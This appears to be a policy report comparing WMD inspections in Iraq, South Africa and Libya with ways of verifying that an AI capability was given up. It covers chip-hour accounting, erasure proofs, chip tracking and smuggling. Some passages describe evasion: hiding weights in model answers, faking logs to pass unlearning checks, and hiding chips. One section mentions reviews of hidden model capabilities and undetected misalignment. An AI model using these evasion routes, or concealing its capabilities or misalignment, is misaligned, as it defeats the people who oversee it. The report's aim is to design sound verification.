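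These replies only partly answer the objection. M is partly a guess about a disaster that has not happened, and anyone who imagines a bad enough disaster can push the threshold close to zero. If M is 999 times F, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and nobody can estimate the chance of a secret weapons programme that precisely. A very low threshold also gives the accused state little reason to cooperate, because no evidence it could realistically provide would be enough. The formula usefully shows what a government must believe about M and F to justify acting on weak evidence, but a government that wants a war probably shouldn't be the only one to estimate them.

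### South Africa's missing bombs

South Africa also destroyed its weapons in secret, but it was later able to give inspectors much better evidence than Iraq could. It had built six nuclear bombs of a simple type that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another, and had made the uranium core for a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk gave a written order to end the programme in February 1990. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material in October. De Klerk did not reveal the bombs to the public until 24 March 1993. Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee in charge of the dismantling, argued that South Africa had no obligation to disclose a programme that had ended before it joined the treaty.

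Meanwhile, inspectors saw parts of the old programme without recognising them. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes a visit to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where the team saw a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp beside one wall. The team's hosts said the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team found no evidence of a nuclear test there, and there had been none, but South Africa had drilled two deep shafts at the site in the 1970s to prepare for one. According to Stumpf, South Africa put up a corrugated iron shed over one of the shafts in 1987, and this was almost certainly the building the team saw.

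The team also toured the abandoned Building 5000 at the main nuclear research centre. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) says that South Africa probably made its early weapons there. Inspectors had been able to visit every place they asked to see. Yet their 1992 report did not mention any indication of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*.

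It did mention that the uranium accounts failed to balance. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a little enriched uranium and much more depleted uranium. Inspectors can compare how much uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, goes in and how much comes out. At the pilot plant that had made the bomb material, some seemed to be missing. Cochran calculated from South African statements that the shortfall was between 88 and 105 kilograms, enough for nearly two bombs by his estimates.

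The problem was the plant's waste, about 371 tonnes of depleted uranium, which was worth so little that the staff had not measured it carefully. It contained 0.456 per cent uranium-235 on average, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. Across 371 tonnes, that error amounts to about 263 kilograms of uranium-235, much more than the apparent shortfall. If such errors are normally distributed, a shortfall of 100 kilograms is less than 8 per cent more likely if South Africa had hidden 100 kilograms than if it had hidden nothing. This likelihood ratio, based on a real plant's figures, is nearly as close to one as the invented ratio for Iraq.

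South Africa might have stayed under suspicion for years if inspectors had had only the balance, but they also had the plant's records. The rules required South Africa to keep them for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", as the IAEA put it. They included the plant's electricity consumption since 1980. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team studied many thousands of records of how the plant had run and when it had shut down, along with technical reports on how much uranium it had lost in chemical reactions. The records explained much of the shortfall. The team also used them to work out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, and the result was consistent with South Africa's declaration.

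To hide two bombs' worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to falsify years of operating logs and power records so that they all agreed. That is possible, but far harder than hiding a few invoices. South Africa had also kept the uranium after melting down the bomb cores, so inspectors could measure it, whereas Iraq had poured its anthrax onto the ground.

The evidence on the bombs was thinner. Inspectors compared South Africa's handwritten lists of dismantled parts with its logbooks from building the weapons, and the serial numbers on surviving parts matched. But there were no records of how South Africa had taken apart its first device or the experimental models, or of how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the programme. Officials had finished destroying most of the secret documents on 23 March 1993, the day before de Klerk's announcement.

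Kelley recounts that South Africa let inspectors see every site they asked for, though the inspectors had agreed not to ask about foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the bombs. In the IAEA's journal in 1995, von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos stressed how much the inspectors' work had depended on South African help with closed plants and old archives.

In September 1993 the IAEA found no indication that any sensitive part of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme remained in usable form, but it still had to explain a discrepancy at a second plant, which made low-enriched fuel for power stations. The Institute for Science and International Security reported in May 1994 that doubts remained and that the African National Congress, Nelson Mandela's party, had greeted de Klerk's announcement with suspicion. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear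 material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for until 2010. Kelley attributes the later delays to difficult accounting, such as measuring the uranium in drums of mixed waste, rather than to fear that the programme would return.

The public still has to take much of this on trust. Cochran estimated that the pilot plant had made the equivalent of about 735 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, and complained that South Africa would not publish the real figure. A decade later the Carnegie Endowment (2004) reported estimates of about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium still in the country and another 55 kilograms enriched to 80 per cent. South Africa had used some of its enriched uranium as reactor fuel and diluted some, which may explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

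### Libya's second declaration

Libya gave up its banned weapons programmes in December 2003, a few months after the invasion of Iraq and two months after Britain and others intercepted a large shipment of parts for its uranium centrifuges. It also handed over nuclear bomb drawings that had come from Pakistan. This was good evidence of candour because Western intelligence agencies had not known about the drawings, and Libya could have kept them by saying nothing.

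Two weapons engineers, one of them Kelley, then checked whether Libya had started to build the bomb. They spent about 30 person-days in the field and visited about 20 places. They noticed that everything Libya had declared was within about 100 kilometres of Tripoli, but had no information pointing to sites elsewhere. Libya refused to show them government orders and financial records, apparently to protect officials from corruption charges, and no one could tell whether it had kept another copy of the drawings. Even so, Libya's account of its nuclear programme has held up. *Lessons Learned From Denuclearizing States* (Kerr, 2019) lists Libya among the countries that completely ended their programmes, and by 2018 the IAEA had concluded that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material.

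Libya's account of its chemical weapons proved inaccurate. When it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004, it declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent, several thousand empty aerial bombs and several production facilities, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons*. It destroyed the bombs within weeks and about half of the mustard by February 2011, when the disposal plant broke down just as the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began.

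Inspectors returned that November, after Gaddafi's fall, and confirmed that the rest of the declared stock was still in place (OPCW, 2011). On 28 November the new government declared more mustard agent, which Gaddafi's government had never declared. In January 2012 inspectors verified it and, at Libya's request, examined artillery shells and other munitions and determined that they were also chemical weapons. The new declaration brought Libya's total to 26.3 tonnes, so Gaddafi's government had left out roughly 5 per cent of its most dangerous chemicals.

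Accounts conflict on whether the shells contained chemical agent. An OPCW spokesman said at the time that they were "not loaded with agents", according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*. The OPCW later described the find as munitions filled with mustard, and the Arms Control Association's *Libya Finishes Destroying Mustard Agent* also reports that the undeclared agent was in artillery projectiles and aerial bombs. The first inspection may have been incomplete, or the spokesman may have been talking about different shells.

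According to IDSA's *2011 Libyan Disclosures*, the inspectors found all the new material at the Ruwagha depot, where Libya also kept the mustard agent it had declared in 2004. If the material had been there all along, inspectors had visited the depot for years without finding it. They had come to check declared stock and may have had no reason to open other bunkers. Alternatively, the new authorities may have moved the weapons there from elsewhere. It is unclear whether Gaddafi's officials hid the weapons deliberately or lost track of them.

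Libya's example shows that broad cooperation is much stronger evidence against a large hidden programme than against a small hidden remnant. A government with a large secret programme would find it hard to open 20 sites and surrender its bomb drawings, but one keeping back a tonne of mustard agent could do both easily. Cooperation also may not last. Kelley recalls that Libya's openness with the nuclear inspectors ended quickly once it had the end to sanctions and the renewed oil sales it wanted.

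### What made the evidence informative

Inspectors did best when there was material they could still measure, such as South Africa's uranium and the chemicals that Syria and Libya had declared. For Iraq's anthrax and VX, they had only soil samples and estimates of what the equipment could have made.

The kind of weapon also mattered. Inspectors could largely confirm Iraq's and Libya's accounts of their nuclear programs, but the same governments' chemical accounts either couldn't be confirmed or turned out to be wrong. The large plants that enrich uranium leave traces in purchase orders, power use and the environment, while a few hundred shells can sit in a bunker without leaving any. This comparison is more useful than most because the government and its motives stay roughly the same. It is still imperfect, because some kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in Mosul in 2014,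 about two years after the IAEA had cleared Iraq.

Records were most useful when people had made them at the time for some other purpose, such as running a plant or paying for goods, and when there were too many to forge consistently. Saddam's officials and Assad's could produce few such records about the weapons in dispute. Iraq did have them for the aluminium tubes, and the IAEA made rapid progress on that question.

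Information from outside the government helped inspectors look beyond the declaration. The seized centrifuge parts gave Libya a strong reason to disclose its nuclear programme. No similar lead seems to have pointed inspectors to the missing mustard until Gaddafi's successors reported it. Syria's hidden munitions were also revealed only after a change of government. Global Issues reported that the UN official Izumi Nakamitsu, briefing the Security Council in June 2026, credited the new authorities' help with access and documents. New governments are often better sources on hidden weapons because they have less to lose from exposing their predecessors' secrets.

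That also strengthens the South African case. The ANC distrusted de Klerk's account and took power a year after he gave it. Mandela's government then had the means to look for hidden uranium or bombs and a good reason to disclose any it found, but none has come to light.

Four countries are too few to show which of these five conditions matters most, because five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. South Africa, for example, had surviving material, thousands of records, a weapon that was hard to make and a government that wanted to be believed, so nobody can tell how it would have fared if one of these had been missing.

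Iraq, Syria and Libya all came under new scrutiny when their governments fell. A state that kept a few weapons and whose government survived might look exactly like a success. South Africa counts as a success mainly because of the inspectors' own work, which is now hard to recheck. The inspectors had advised South Africa to destroy its remaining archive after three months so that nobody could copy the bombs. According to Kelley, in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its own files on the day-to-day inspections, and when some of them turned up in 2008, it shredded them.

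## Could a state or company prove that it had given up an AI capability?

An AI company could delete every known copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove that none was left. It would be in roughly the same position as Iraq, which secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 and could not prove it. The comparison is an inference from Iraq's history, and it is inexact because a model is a file rather than a physical weapon. Most of the differences make proof harder, but AI companies, unlike Iraq, can still create the records they would need.

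A company trains a model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, which produces the model's weights, a file of numbers that determines how the model responds. A company or state that says it has given up an AI capability might mean that it has deleted the weights, that it has removed a dangerous skill from a model it is keeping, or that it will not train models above a certain size. Evidence that supports one of these claims may be worthless for another.

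### Why deletion leaves so little to find

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes almost the same problem for software that Iraq faced with its weapons. Once other states know that a model exists, it may be infeasible to show them that all the copies have been deleted, "even if they had been". The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

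Deleting an AI model's weights leaves less evidence than destroying weapons. Iraq's destroyed bombs left base plates in the ground, and live anthrax survived where Iraq had dumped it, but a properly wiped drive holds only zeros or random data, whatever was there before. Inspectors could also set an upper limit on Iraq's arsenal by counting the casings and chemicals it had bought. They can't limit the number of copies of a model this way, because copying a file uses up almost nothing and leaves the original intact. If a company deletes 40 copies, purchase records won't show whether it had a 41st.

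A hidden copy would not need a large data centre either. According to Barnett, training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it.

Deleting a model also leaves the people who know how to train it again, much as Iraq kept its chemists. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This might be manageable, because relatively few people can improve on the most advanced models, but some could move to a country that refuses to cooperate.

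### Checking one machine or every machine

Inspectors can verify that a machine in front of them has erased a model. In a proof of secure erasure, they fill the machine's storage with random data, which no one can compress, and then ask for the data back. A machine with 8 terabytes of storage that returns all 8 correctly has no room left for a one-terabyte model. The inspectors must know how much storage the machine has and disconnect it so that it cannot keep the random data somewhere else.

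Another method, hardware attestation, can show what software a machine is running. The machine's chip signs a statement about the software with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip, and inspectors check the signature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, says that security features on chips could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of how the chips are used. But it also lists severe problems, including suppliers that one side may not trust. If a government suspects that the manufacturer kept a copy of the key, it has little reason to trust the signature.

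Neither method can detect a copy on a drive in somebody's desk. *Proving Erasure* (2019), a cryptography paper, explains that a server holding ordinary data cannot prove that it kept no secret backup, because nobody can detect the act of copying. Copying an unknown quantum state, however, is physically impossible. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains that cryptographers have used this fact to design schemes in which a server can certify that it has deleted encrypted data. These schemes don't help with today's models, because their weights are ordinary files.

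Encryption may partly solve this problem. Baker and colleagues mention that weights could be kept encrypted so that only specially secured chips can decrypt them. A company could then give up a model by destroying the keys in those chips while inspectors watched. Stray copies of the encrypted file would be useless, and inspectors would have to check a fixed number of chips instead of an unknown number of files.

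This would work only if the weights had never existed unencrypted anywhere else, so the company would have to set it up before training began. It might also fail eventually because, as *Proving Erasure* points out, somebody can store an encrypted message until its encryption becomes obsolete. That may matter less for a model than for a diplomatic secret, since an old model will probably look weak by then.

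### Removing a skill and keeping the model

Most companies would rather remove a dangerous skill from a model than delete the model. Researchers call removing particular data or knowledge from a trained model "unlearning". The obvious check, asking the model questions it should no longer be able to answer, can't prove that the information is gone, because a model can fail to answer and still contain it.

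*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) shows that when exact formulas produce a model from features fixed in advance, engineers can delete some of the data and get exactly the model they would have got by starting again without it. Nearly all leading models are instead trained by gradient descent, in which a computer adjusts the weights little by little over a long run. The paper concludes that outputs cannot show that data are gone from these models, because an edited model can pass every test of its outputs while the information stays in its earlier layers. The paper's experiments did not include language models, so its exact method is still far from applying to the systems that worry governments.

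A dishonest company could also alter its training logs, or retrain the final model just enough to pass the checks. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, assumes a provider that controls the whole training process and can do either. Syria had a similar advantage when it was the main source of information about its own chemical programme.

Cryptography can remove some of that freedom. In the scheme of *Proof of Unlearning* (2022), the provider publishes a digest of its model, a short code calculated from the weights. Nobody can feasibly find different weights with the same digest, so the provider has committed itself to one particular model. After removing the data, it publishes a new digest and gives customers a mathematical proof that its answers to test questions came from the new model. The provider may still have a copy of the old model, though, so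 a company that proves it has removed a skill still has to prove that it deleted the original.

### Records made at the time

South Africa persuaded inspectors partly because its enrichment plant had kept operating records for years before anyone thought of showing them to outsiders. AI companies could keep similar records specifically for inspection and make them much harder to forge.

Much of the work on this goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory for inspectors to retrieve later. The company would save enough information about each training run to prove how it had arrived at those weights. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

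A company might save its weights every few hours during training, along with the code and the order in which it used the data, and give inspectors a digest of each file that day. Later, the inspectors pick a stretch of the run at random, repeat it on a computer they trust, and check whether they get the next set of saved weights. If the company changed a file in the meantime, the file would no longer match its digest. If a chip's snapshot fits none of the declared runs, the company would have to explain the mismatch.

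Inspectors could check a random sample of the snapshots instead of all of them. If 6 per cent came from an undeclared run, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.94⁵⁰). If only one in a thousand did, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell small violations from statistical noise with methods based on sampling and approximation.

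A digest fixes the date of a record but does not make it true, so a company could commit to a false log on the day it wrote it. Repeating parts of the run makes this deception much harder. If the method works, it gives inspectors a list of the models that a known group of chips has produced. UNMOVIC never had an equivalent list for Iraq's R-400 bombs.

Inspectors would still need to know whether anyone had copied the weights. Someone could smuggle them out by hiding them, a little at a time, in the model's ordinary answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes logging every question and answer, along with the exact version of the model and the random seed used for each answer. An isolated server then reruns a random sample of the questions on a trusted copy of the model. If the trusted copy would not have given the logged answer, that answer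 may contain hidden data. The log could support a later claim that no one had smuggled the weights out this way, but it would not show whether an employee had copied them to a portable drive.

Witnesses could cover some of what the logs don't record, as they did for the weapons Iraq destroyed under supervision. But a witness who arrives on the day of deletion sees only the copies the company shows them. Someone who has worked inside the company for a year may know where the backups are and who had access to them.

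In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposes something similar for a different purpose. He wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, much as banks sometimes have embedded supervisors, and calls this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do. That is a promising start, but the plan is mainly about safety practices, not about proving that models no longer exist.

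Most of the technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect that cheats could evade the hardware layers until much more research is done. States could start using the human layers fairly soon, but how well these work depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal those people are.

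### A balance of chip-hours

Nobody can count the copies of a file, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements rely on counting computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft international agreement, as Barnett summarises it, would ban training runs above a certain size and gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests first excluding computers that could not support a large training run, such as those of private individuals, and then checking that nobody is using the rest for such a run.

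This is the material balance again, with chip-hours in place of chemicals. In an invented example, the owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips has to account for 90 days of use. The chips provide 100,000 × 90 × 24, or 216 million chip-hours. The owner's declared work explains 94 per cent of them, which leaves about 13 million unexplained. Chips may have stood idle between jobs or broken down, or the owner may have trained a model in secret.

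The missing 13 million chip-hours are equivalent to running 6,000 chips for 90 days. Baker and colleagues define large-scale AI development as work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, so an account that is 94 per cent complete could hide the kind of run that inspectors are looking for. But an honest data centre could easily have a gap of the same size. Inspectors could not tell from the gap alone whether a run had been hidden, just as they could not tell from Iraq's missing mustard shells whether Iraq had kept them.

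Electricity readings could help show whether the unexplained chips were working. If a working chip draws 700 watts and an idle one 100, the data centre's chips would have used about 151 gigawatt-hours over the period with the unexplained chips working, and about 143 with them idle. A good meter would detect this difference of around 5 per cent.

Inspectors cannot use a power meter to distinguish a secret run from a legitimate job that crashed and restarted, since both use power. The owner could also overstate how much computing a job needs. If a job declared at 100 million chip-hours needed only 90 million, the other 10 million could go to a secret run without leaving a gap in the account. To catch this, inspectors have to know how efficiently the job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

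Inspectors can count chips years later, as they counted Iraq's Scud missiles, but someone has to measure computing while it happens because it can't be measured afterward.

Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability, so the gap that inspectors can safely tolerate will shrink. Barnett cites estimates that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If a dangerous model takes 13 million chip-hours to train today, after two years it would take about 1.4 million at the slow rate, or 0.7 per cent of the data centre's total in the example. At the fast rate it would take some 3,600, which is 150 chips working for a day, and no account of a large data centre could be precise enough to rule out a gap that small. Agreements based on chip-hours would therefore become less reliable each year unless they also restricted some research, as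 the draft agreement does.

### Who should bear the burden of proof?

Baker and colleagues use two terms from computer security: the Prover must show its compliance, and the Verifier checks it. This puts the burden of proof on the Prover, as the Security Council did with Iraq. If the Prover refuses to cooperate, the Verifier could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make refusal itself an offence.

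The second rule seems better because it would let a government punish a company for blocking an inspection or failing to keep its logs without having to claim that the company still has the model. Officials could still treat missing evidence as proof, as American officials did in 2003, but separate offences would give governments another way to respond to it.

The burden of proof should also depend on what the company was told to keep. A company has little excuse for losing logs that the agreement required, but it may never have recorded who copied a model it trained years before the agreement, and presuming its guilt in that case would produce false alarms. But if old models get the benefit of the doubt, a cheat will claim that its hidden model is old. A sensible compromise is to require a full list of existing models, with their digests, by a fixed date. After that date, the company would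 have to explain any model missing from the list.

AI companies already claim that their models lack certain dangerous properties, and outsiders have to judge those claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment. They had only Anthropic's own report, so they could test its argument but could not inspect the company.

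Better access creates another difficulty, because evaluators may not be able to publish what they see. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw a great deal of unpublished data on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones relied on redacted material, but readers have to trust the evaluators about that material, much as outsiders have had to trust the IAEA about South Africa's uranium.

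In September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Audits will produce more evidence, but someone still has to decide which side an inconclusive audit counts against.

### What would count as enough?

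In early 2003 UNMOVIC thought its list of ways to resolve the open questions about Iraq could be used to judge Iraq's actions, according to a summary carried by Scoop. The idea was good but came twelve years too late, when much of the evidence the list required no longer existed.

An AI agreement could include such a list from the start, while companies can still create the evidence. The table shows an example for a company that promises to delete a model.

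| Open question | What would close it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which models did the company train? | Digests from the time of training, and random stretches of each run that inspectors have repeated | It trained one on chips that inspectors do not know about |
| Is the model gone from the declared machines? | Inspectors watch the deletion and test the storage | Somebody left a drive off the list |
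| Did anyone copy it earlier? | Records of file transfers, and private interviews with everyone who had access | Someone copied it before the records began |
| What were the unexplained chip-hours? | Fault reports and power readings from the time | A small run fits within the margin of error |
| Is the company rebuilding it? | Continued monitoring of chips and interviews with researchers | Training has become cheap enough to escape notice |

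Every row of the table has some remaining doubt in its last column. If the agreement demanded certainty, the company could never finish proving that it had complied, and it would conclude, as Saddam did about sanctions, that complying would not end the restrictions. So the parties have to agree in advance to accept the evidence in the middle column as enough, and to reopen a question only if they get new information.

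Inspectors can judge whether a state has given up a capability while acknowledging that some questions remain unanswered. The Arms Control Association recounts that in 2003 the IAEA considered that it had accomplished its main task of eliminating Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, but still gave Iraq a list of further actions to resolve the remaining questions.

UNMOVIC also expected that some questions would never be answered satisfactorily, and thought stronger monitoring could compensate. Whether it could for AI depends on how many chips a model needs to be dangerous. If it needs thousands, inspectors who watch large data centres would have a fair chance of noticing a secret copy in use. If a few chips are enough to cause serious harm, monitoring would have to reach very small groups of chips, and Barnett thinks containing such a model may be prohibitively difficult. States could switch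 off their AI chips and let rivals check that they were off, but they would lose the benefits of all their other AI. Barnett concludes that never training such a model would be far less burdensome, and the history of Iraq's anthrax gives that view some support.

### Making a late confession safe

Engineers may have left old backups on many machines, so even an honest company will probably find a copy it had forgotten, much as Iraqi teams forgot the precursor in Samarra. The agreement should make it easy to report such a find, because a company that expects to be treated as a cheat may quietly delete the copy instead, repeating Iraq's mistake of 1991.

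A company that cares only about penalties will confess to keeping a hidden copy if the penalty for confessing is less than the penalty for being caught multiplied by the chance that inspectors will find the copy. If the penalty for being caught is 100 and the chance is 20 per cent, the penalty for confessing has to be below 20. Iraqi officials thought the two penalties would be about the same. A company that thought so too would confess only if it was certain to be caught.

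If C is zero, however, a dishonest company can hide a copy, keep using it and confess when inspectors get close. American officials had accused Iraq of doing roughly this. The parties could let companies correct their declarations without penalty for the first few months, then gradually raise the penalty for correcting them while keeping it well below the penalty for discovery. Once inspectors had asked about a particular model or site, the lower penalty would no longer apply to it.

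Low penalties would not solve the other half of the cheater's dilemma, which is that a confession makes the rest of the declaration look less believable, as Iraq's did in 1995. Records from the time would help an honest company. If it admits to a forgotten backup, and its logs show when an engineer made the copy and that no machine has opened it since, inspectors would be left with few new questions. A company that reveals a whole undeclared model has no such defence, and inspectors would be right to check everything else it has told them more closely.

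Employees need protection too, since they will often know about a stray copy of a model before the company's lawyers do. Baker and colleagues favour narrow whistleblower programmes in which staff report to inspectors and not to the public. Companies should find these easier to accept, because an employee could reveal a hidden model without also revealing how to build it.

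## How could an AI declaration be incomplete without inspectors noticing?

A company could give inspectors perfect records of every data centre on its list and train a banned model in one that it left off. Syria similarly left weapons and sites out of its chemical declaration. Applying that history to AI is an inference, but Baker and colleagues already divide the AI problem along these lines, using a framework adapted from the IAEA. The IAEA asks whether a declaration is "correct" and then whether it is "complete". For AI, completeness means that declared data centres do no unexplained work and that nobody has a large number of chips elsewhere. Accounting for chip-hours can partly check the first condition.

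Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models need less computing. Without that search, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

### What a clean sample proves

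In a hypothetical example, a company declares 10,000 chips. Inspectors pick 300 of them at random, check what each has been running and find no violations. If 1 per cent of the declared chips had broken the rules, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). The inspectors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 1 per cent of the declared chips, or 100 of them, broke the rules. If their check detects only half of the violations in the sample, that limit rises to about 2 per cent.

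Now suppose the company has another 5,000 chips in a warehouse that it never declared. The inspectors sampled only declared chips, so they would have got the same clean sample whether or not the warehouse existed. As evidence about the warehouse, the sample has a likelihood ratio of exactly one, and checking all 10,000 declared chips would not change that. The company also has no reason to risk forbidden work on chips that inspectors might check if it can do that work in the warehouse, so a careful cheat would probably pass every test.

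### Following the chips

Inspectors need information from outside the declaration to learn about the warehouse. Manufacturers are an obvious source because there are few of them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An international body could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a monitored data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes an early version of this idea, in which every chip would have a unique identifier and states would regularly report where their chips were.

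Registering new chips would not account for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent, though it was looking for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the remaining chips, but that would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough to train at least ten leading models at once.

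A sales record also goes out of date when somebody resells the chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the smuggling that followed is the best evidence of how many chips can go missing. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China computing power equivalent to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

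The estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations cover almost 300,000, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. It assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a central value of 25 per cent based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. A second calculation, from the number of Chinese dealers and the volumes they sell, gave a similar total, so the order of magnitude is probably right. But inspectors who didn't know whether they were finding 10 or 80 per cent of the hidden chips could say very little about whether a declaration was complete.

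Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. That leaves a gap of about 50,000 in Megaspeed's material balance. Those chips may be in China, in storage or somewhere the count missed.

Cheats can also fool a physical count. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, the defendants allegedly used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Fortune (2026) reported that Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

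Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CyberScoop. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) noted that this was the first time he had acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling", that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it suspected of diverting them, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was diverting chips.

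A manufacturer may not know where its chips end up, and it earns money from the sales it would have to question, so inspectors should compare its records with other sources, such as customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers would have to falsify both countries' records to hide such a trade. Tracing individual shipments is much slower. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

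Chips could also report their own location. Nvidia has introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would track chips through their firmware, the basic software that controls them. The draft treats firmware tracking only as a supplement to other methods, partly because existing chips would need an update. An owner who wanted to hide chips could refuse the update or keep them offline, so tracking would work best if manufacturers built it in before sale.

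### Looking for buildings and electricity

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. Four is a small sample, but the ordinary cooling equipment at smaller sites is a good reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

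That test did not include owners who were trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could fully rule out a concealed site with even 100,000 H100s, though one that size would be difficult to conceal. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that a state could probably power and cool 100,000 chips on the seabed but would struggle to repair them. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians cannot easily reach a sealed capsule under water. Teague and colleagues consider a site underground or inside an ordinary-looking factory more likely.

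Power use may reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters of 16 H100s, about the largest the draft treaty would leave unregistered. With cooling, each cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as about 20 American homes. It runs day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing. Utilities have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, thousands of illegal cannabis farms, each using perhaps 20 to 40 kilowatts, stole electricity. The utility BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, partly by comparing the power that entered each section of the network with what customers' meters recorded.

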